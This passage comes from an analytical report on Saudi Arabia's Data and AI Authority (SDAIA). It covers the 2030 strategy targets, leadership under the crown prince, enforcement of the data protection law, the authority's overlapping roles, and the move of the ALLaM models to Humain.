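- by 2030, build an advantage in a few specialized fields
- after 2030, become a leading economy that exports data and AI products

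SDAIA chose education, government, health care, energy and transport as the first sectors, based partly on Vision 2030's plans. It set up fifteen streams of work, including training, investment funds, immigration rules for foreign specialists and chief data officers in government agencies.

In its strategy, SDAIA expected Saudi Arabia to become a global leader in AI only after 2030. But a press release carried by the Italian news agency ANSA (2020) said the strategy would achieve this by 2030, and Alghamdi made the same prediction in November, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia eyeing AI future ahead of G20 summit* (2020).

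In *Saudi Arabia Unveils National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the consultancy ASG described the strategy as a broad indication of the government's approach and expected details of specific programmes to follow. That was a fair assessment, as SDAIA published no budget for the fifteen streams and did not name an agency responsible for each target. Its implementation timetable also ended in 2025, five years before the targets fell due.

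### The targets for 2030

The strategy's targets differ somewhat from those that officials and the press usually cite. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia rolls out national strategy for data, artificial intelligence* (2020) reports the version Alghamdi gave at the launch, and Saudipedia has a similar list with a figure for specialists.

| Subject | Strategy document | Argaam and Saudipedia |
|---|---|---|
| World rank in AI | No target | Top 15 |
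| World rank in open data | Top 10 | Top 10 |
| World rank in research papers | Top 20 | Top 20 |
| Trained people | About 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts | More than 20,000 |
| Basic data and AI skills | About 40% of the workforce | No target |
| Investment | About SAR 30 billion foreign and 45 billion local | SAR 75 billion |
| Start-ups | About 300 | 300 or more |
| Legislation | "High maturity" | No target |

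The strategy's own list of goals does not include the best-known one, a place among the top fifteen countries in AI. Alghamdi announced that goal, but Argaam's report of the announcement does not mention a specific ranking. Country rankings in AI measure different things, such as research, investment or government readiness, so Saudi Arabia could be in the top fifteen in one but not another.

SDAIA aimed to attract SAR 75 billion, about $20 billion, from foreign and local investors, including the Saudi government. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia eyes SAR 75 bln investment in AI by 2030* (2020) says "the country will invest" this money, which could be misread as a commitment from the state budget. On the same occasion, Alghamdi said that SDAIA aimed to establish 300 AI start-ups, whereas the strategy only set a target for how many there should be.

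Saudipedia repeated the main targets in October 2025, halfway through the decade, but gave no figures on progress. In 2020, SDAIA left open decisions needed to judge the totals, such as whether to count investment that is announced but never spent, and whether a software company that adds an AI feature counts as an AI start-up. The strategy distinguishes experts, who work on innovation, from specialists, who are graduates in the field, but it gives no starting number for either group.

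The clearest activity is in legislation. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists several documents that SDAIA and other technology regulators issued in the months after the Cabinet declared the Year of AI in March 2026. They include a Responsible AI Policy, the risk management framework, a draft AI-First policy and draft guidelines on AI cybersecurity. The government is clearly writing more rules for AI than it was in 2020, but SDAIA never said how it would measure its target of "high maturity".

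## How the structure changed after 2020

SDAIA kept its president and its three bodies after 2020, but the crown prince came to hold both offices above the president. SDAIA also gained the power to issue fines under a data protection law that covers government agencies as well. A new state-backed company, Humain, took up the language models that the NCAI had been building.

### Who is in charge

Under Royal Order A/471, SDAIA reported to the prime minister, then King Salman, and the deputy prime minister, his son Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, chaired its board. In September 2022 the king made the crown prince prime minister. Read literally, the order then required him to give up the chair, since it assigned that role to the deputy prime minister.

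Mohammed bin Salman remained chairman of SDAIA, and in 2026 Okaz gave his titles as prime minister and chairman of the authority. The reporting line also remained, with Saudipedia still describing SDAIA in October 2025 as directly linked to the prime minister. It is unclear whether the king amended the rule about the chair or let his son continue without changing it.

The crown prince is now both SDAIA's chairman and the prime minister to whom the chairman answers, and only the king, as head of state, ranks above him. If the rest of clause 1 still applies, he also appoints the board's other members. He can also preside over the Cabinet, which approved SDAIA's organizational arrangements in 2019 and could presumably revise them.

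The change probably had little practical effect, because the crown prince already led Vision 2030 and had chaired SDAIA from the start. But before 2022, a president or board member who disagreed with the chairman could, at least on paper, turn to someone else in the reporting line.

The king continued to fill the posts below SDAIA's president. In May 2024, Arab News reported, he issued royal orders appointing Sami bin Abdullah Muqeem vice president of SDAIA, the post Saleh Al-Othaim had received in 2019, and putting Al-Rabdi bin Fahd Al-Rabdi (also spelled Al-Rebdi) in charge of the NDMO. In the same orders, he appointed a new secretary-general of the Council of Ministers and senior officials in the finance, commerce, industry and tourism ministries. Because this was a general round of appointments, little can be inferred from it about how the king rated SDAIA's work.

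Hassan (2026) reports in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* that Alghamdi was still president when he addressed the forum in Riyadh on 15 September 2026. The evidence for most of the other posts is older. Okaz identified Muqeem as vice president around the time of the 2025 UN General Assembly session, and the Saudi Ministry of Education identified the NIC's director in November 2025.

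| Post | Last confirmed holder | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of SDAIA | Mohammed bin Salman | 2026 |
| President of SDAIA | Abdullah Alghamdi | September 2026 |
| Vice president of SDAIA | Sami Muqeem | Autumn 2025 |
| Director of the NIC | Esam Al-Wagait | November 2025 |
| Head of the NDMO | Al-Rabdi Al-Rabdi | May 2024 (his appointment) |
| Head of the NCAI | None confirmed since Yaser Al-Onaizan left for Humain | |

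Muqeem, Al-Wagait and Al-Rabdi may well still have been in office in late 2026, but the dates leave room for a change.

### The Digital Government Authority

In 2021 the Saudi government created a second body, the Digital Government Authority, to tell ministries how to use technology. It took over earlier programmes such as Yesser, which had worked since the 2000s to put public services online. The king appointed Ahmed Alsuwaiyan, a former deputy finance minister, as its governor on 3 May 2021.

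The Digital Government Authority is broadly responsible for the services residents use, and SDAIA for the data and AI behind them. DGA Group, an advisory firm that happens to share the authority's initials, calls the authority the kingdom's most important regulator for digital government services and SDAIA the most important for data and AI.

A ministry that opened an online permit service and used AI to check the applications would deal with both SDAIA and the Digital Government Authority, which would set standards for the service and score the ministry in its annual review, Qiyas. The NDMO's rules would cover the applicants' records, and SDAIA's AI guidance would cover the checking software. The National Cybersecurity Authority would add security controls.

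The two authorities' responsibilities overlap more than this example suggests. The Digital Government Authority's remit also includes cloud operations, links between agencies' systems and strategies for emerging technology, all of which SDAIA could also claim. The NIC still runs the Deem cloud and the Nafath login, which could equally belong to a digital government agency. The new authority therefore limited how far SDAIA could expand into online services, but SDAIA kept the systems it already ran.

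In the summer of 2026, SDAIA and the Digital Government Authority were both drafting new rules for the same ministries. SDAIA's draft AI-First Policy would make AI the default consideration for public services and operations. The Digital Government Authority's draft controls would require each agency to appoint a chief enterprise architect, an official who makes its separate IT projects fit a common plan. SDAIA's 2020 strategy had already called for chief data officers, so a small agency could end up with two senior officials who answer to different regulators and oversee largely the same computer systems.

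### Enforcing the data protection law

SDAIA's power to punish offenders came from the Personal Data Protection Law, which the king issued by royal decree in September 2021. The law was due to take effect in March 2022, but it became fully enforceable only on 14 September 2024, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026).

Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* explains that the law made SDAIA its regulator for two years, after which the role might pass to the NDMO, depending on the law's impact and the maturity of the data sector. Even if the two years ran from September 2024, they had ended by 6 October 2026, when SDAIA invited comments on changes to the law's implementing regulations, as Al Watan reported. SDAIA was evidently still in charge of the rules. A transfer would not have changed much, since the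 NDMO is part of SDAIA.

Special committees at SDAIA decide most cases. They can issue a warning or a fine of up to SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million), which they may double for a repeat offence, and can require the offender to publish the final penalty. They may also summon parties, demand internal records and appoint experts. A company has five days to respond after SDAIA notifies it of an alleged violation, and sixty days to appeal the decision in court. Clyde & Co describes the committees as independent, with members who serve fixed terms, but SDAIA writes their rules of procedure.

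Okaz reported in January 2026 that the committees had found violations in 48 cases during 2025. The violations included disclosing personal data without a legal reason, failing to protect it, and sending advertising without consent.

SDAIA announced more penalties at the end of June 2026, both fines and warnings. Okaz lists the main violations:

- using personal data for direct marketing without explicit consent
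- lacking the means to answer people's requests about their data promptly
- failing to report a leak to SDAIA within 72 hours of learning of it
- failing to take proper measures to protect data
- failing to appoint a data protection officer where the law requires one

The announcement shows that SDAIA uses its new power against ordinary commercial abuses such as unwanted advertising. But it gave no names, amounts or total number of decisions, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the fines were large enough to deter a big company, or whether any government agency was among the offenders.

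Saudi Arabia's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2024) defines a "controller" as any public entity, private company or individual that decides why and how to process personal data. The law therefore covers ministries and SDAIA's own bodies as well as shops and banks, though with some exemptions for the state.

SDAIA's authority over AI itself is weaker. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the kingdom has no dedicated AI law, so SDAIA works mainly through principles, frameworks and guidelines. Its AI risk framework, which DGA Group dates to July 2026 and Gowling WLG to April, is not binding.

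A draft Responsible AI Policy would extend SDAIA's oversight of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible Artificial Intelligence Policy* dates the start of the consultation to 3 April 2026. The draft covers government, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications. According to DGA Group, it would sort AI systems by risk, require operators to register them and introduce audits. If SDAIA adopts it in that form, its oversight of AI would begin to resemble its oversight of personal data, although a policy, unlike a law, cannot create fines.

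### One authority with several roles

SDAIA promotes AI, runs large government data systems and enforces the rules on personal data. These roles can conflict. Because SDAIA wants ministries to adopt AI quickly, it has a reason to go easy on a ministry that misuses data in doing so. It also has a reason to play down leaks from its own systems, which it would also investigate.

If personal data leaked from the NIC's Absher portal, and the NIC counted as the controller, the NIC would have 72 hours to report the leak to SDAIA, its own parent. A committee working under SDAIA's rules would then decide whether to penalize the NIC.

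In June 2026 SDAIA issued a Data Monetization Policy, which lets government agencies earn money from products and services based on their data. Agencies may not sell the raw data, and private buyers may use the products only for licensed purposes. SDAIA now sets the terms on which the state makes money from data, which complicates its job of protecting the people the data describes.

Most published criticism approaches the problem differently. SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights organization, found that the 2021 text of the law met international standards in many respects, but objected to its vague exceptions for security, the kingdom's reputation and public authorities. For instance, a public body may process data without consent for security or judicial purposes. SMEX was most concerned about enforcement, given the kingdom's record on human rights and surveillance. Splitting SDAIA in two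 would not address that concern, which is about the state as a whole.

Foreign technology companies, by contrast, complain that SDAIA regulates too much. CCIA, an industry association, objects in *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in Middle East Africa* (2025) to "extensive government control over digital infrastructure" and to new compliance and registration duties in SDAIA's consultations. Its members sell cloud services, so they have an interest in lighter rules. Their objection is still relevant to SDAIA's roles, because a foreign cloud company would have to follow data rules set by an authority that runs its own government cloud.

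Inhumain's *Saudi Arabia AI Regulation* comes closest to making the objection itself. It points out that the crown prince chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the state fund behind Humain, and also controls SDAIA, which regulates Humain. The website is anonymous and therefore a weak source, but the offices it lists are public, and it follows from them that SDAIA is not structurally independent of Humain.

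There are also arguments for this arrangement. Few people in any government understand both large data systems and data law, and an authority that employs them can write workable rules. The committees' fixed terms give members some protection, and companies can appeal to a court, though this is a weaker safeguard than it would be elsewhere. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia*, a report on internet freedom, describes the judiciary as largely subordinate to the executive, with judges appointed by the king. That matters more when a resident complains about a security agency than when a shop contests an advertising fine.

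SDAIA has publicly explained its enforcement only in general terms. In the June announcement, it said its aims were to protect individuals' data and strengthen trust in digital transactions. These aims do not address the question of conflicting roles.

SDAIA's plans for outside auditors may help more. In the summer of 2026 it consulted on licensing private firms to audit how organizations handle personal data and to certify those that comply. These firms could audit the NIC as well as banks, and would not help run either. But they would depend on SDAIA for their licenses, so they might hesitate to embarrass it. It would be simpler to judge SDAIA's impartiality if it published the names of offenders, including public bodies.

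### Humain and the ALLaM models

The crown prince launched Humain in May 2025 as a PIF company. It runs data centers, sells cloud services and develops AI models, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, now owns 49% of it. Humain's main model is the NCAI's ALLaM, which it also offers to the public through a free chat app.

For users' purposes, the model has therefore moved to Humain, which now develops and distributes it. At least one senior person, Al-Onaizan, also moved there.

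A formal transfer is harder to establish. Arabic Agentic AI, an unofficial website, states that responsibility for building models and infrastructure passed from SDAIA to Humain, while SDAIA kept policy and regulation. That fits the known facts, but the site is not a primary source. No official document confirms who owns the rights to the original models or how many of Al-Onaizan's team followed him. Humain might have taken over the whole group, in which case the center would have lost most of its technical staff. It might instead have hired part of the group, or it might have licensed the models and built its own team, which would have taken few people from the center.

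A company can sell shares, sign commercial partnerships and pay market salaries more easily than a government center can. Within months of its launch, Humain had agreements with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Moving the country's main language model to Humain also reduces SDAIA's conflict of interest, because a regulator that no longer builds the model has less reason to favor it. Some conflict remains because the crown prince heads both organizations.

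Humain has also begun to serve ministries directly. DGA Group reports that the Ministry of Commerce has adopted a Humain cluster of Nvidia's B300 chips. Before 2025, a ministry that needed help with AI would more likely have gone to SDAIA. If the Ministry of Commerce processes its records on Humain's machines, either the NIC keeps the stored copy or its exclusive right to store government data is narrower than it appears.

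### The NCAI and the ethics center

ICAIRE, an AI ethics center in Riyadh, now has stronger legal standing than the NCAI. It began work in mid-2023, after Saudi Arabia decided to establish it. UNESCO's member states later granted it "Category 2" status, which means it works under UNESCO's auspices without being part of UNESCO. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research and Ethics* calls it the first such center devoted to AI ethics.

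The Cabinet approved ICAIRE's statute in August 2026, with the crown prince presiding. The statute made the center formally independent, which A/471 did not do for the NCAI. Alghamdi said that SDAIA "cooperates" with ICAIRE to achieve its aims, Okaz reported, whereas the NCAI is organizationally linked to SDAIA.

Both centers officially support AI research and build skills, but ICAIRE's work is mostly international. It advises countries on AI policy, helps them apply UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and runs an AI Olympiad and a programme for women in AI. The NCAI's known projects, such as eye screening and crop prediction, were practical systems for Saudi agencies.

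The difference in legal form may come from that difference in work. An international center has to sign agreements with a UN body and foreign universities, as ICAIRE did with UNESCO and the Saudi government in September 2024, and legal personality makes this much easier. The NCAI could rely on SDAIA to sign for it. ICAIRE worked for three years before it got its statute, so a center without one is not necessarily inactive. By then, the NCAI had existed for seven years with only a single clause in place of a statute.

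According to outside accounts, the NCAI still existed in 2026. Saudipedia listed it as one of SDAIA's three executive entities in October 2025, and DGA Group did the same in July 2026, describing its job as AI research, innovation and deployment. Neither list is SDAIA's own organization chart, and both may repeat the structure in the 2019 order. They are reasonable evidence that the government has not formally abolished or merged the center, but whether SDAIA's current chart shows it as a separate body is unconfirmed.

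It is also unclear from the lists how much work the center still does. Humain has the center's best-known model and its former chief executive. SDAIA takes credit for training, including a scheme called Samai that Alghamdi said had taught more than a million citizens about AI in a year. Research continues at the joint centers with universities, where the NCAI represented SDAIA in the early 2020s. Applied projects for ministries would still suit the NCAI.
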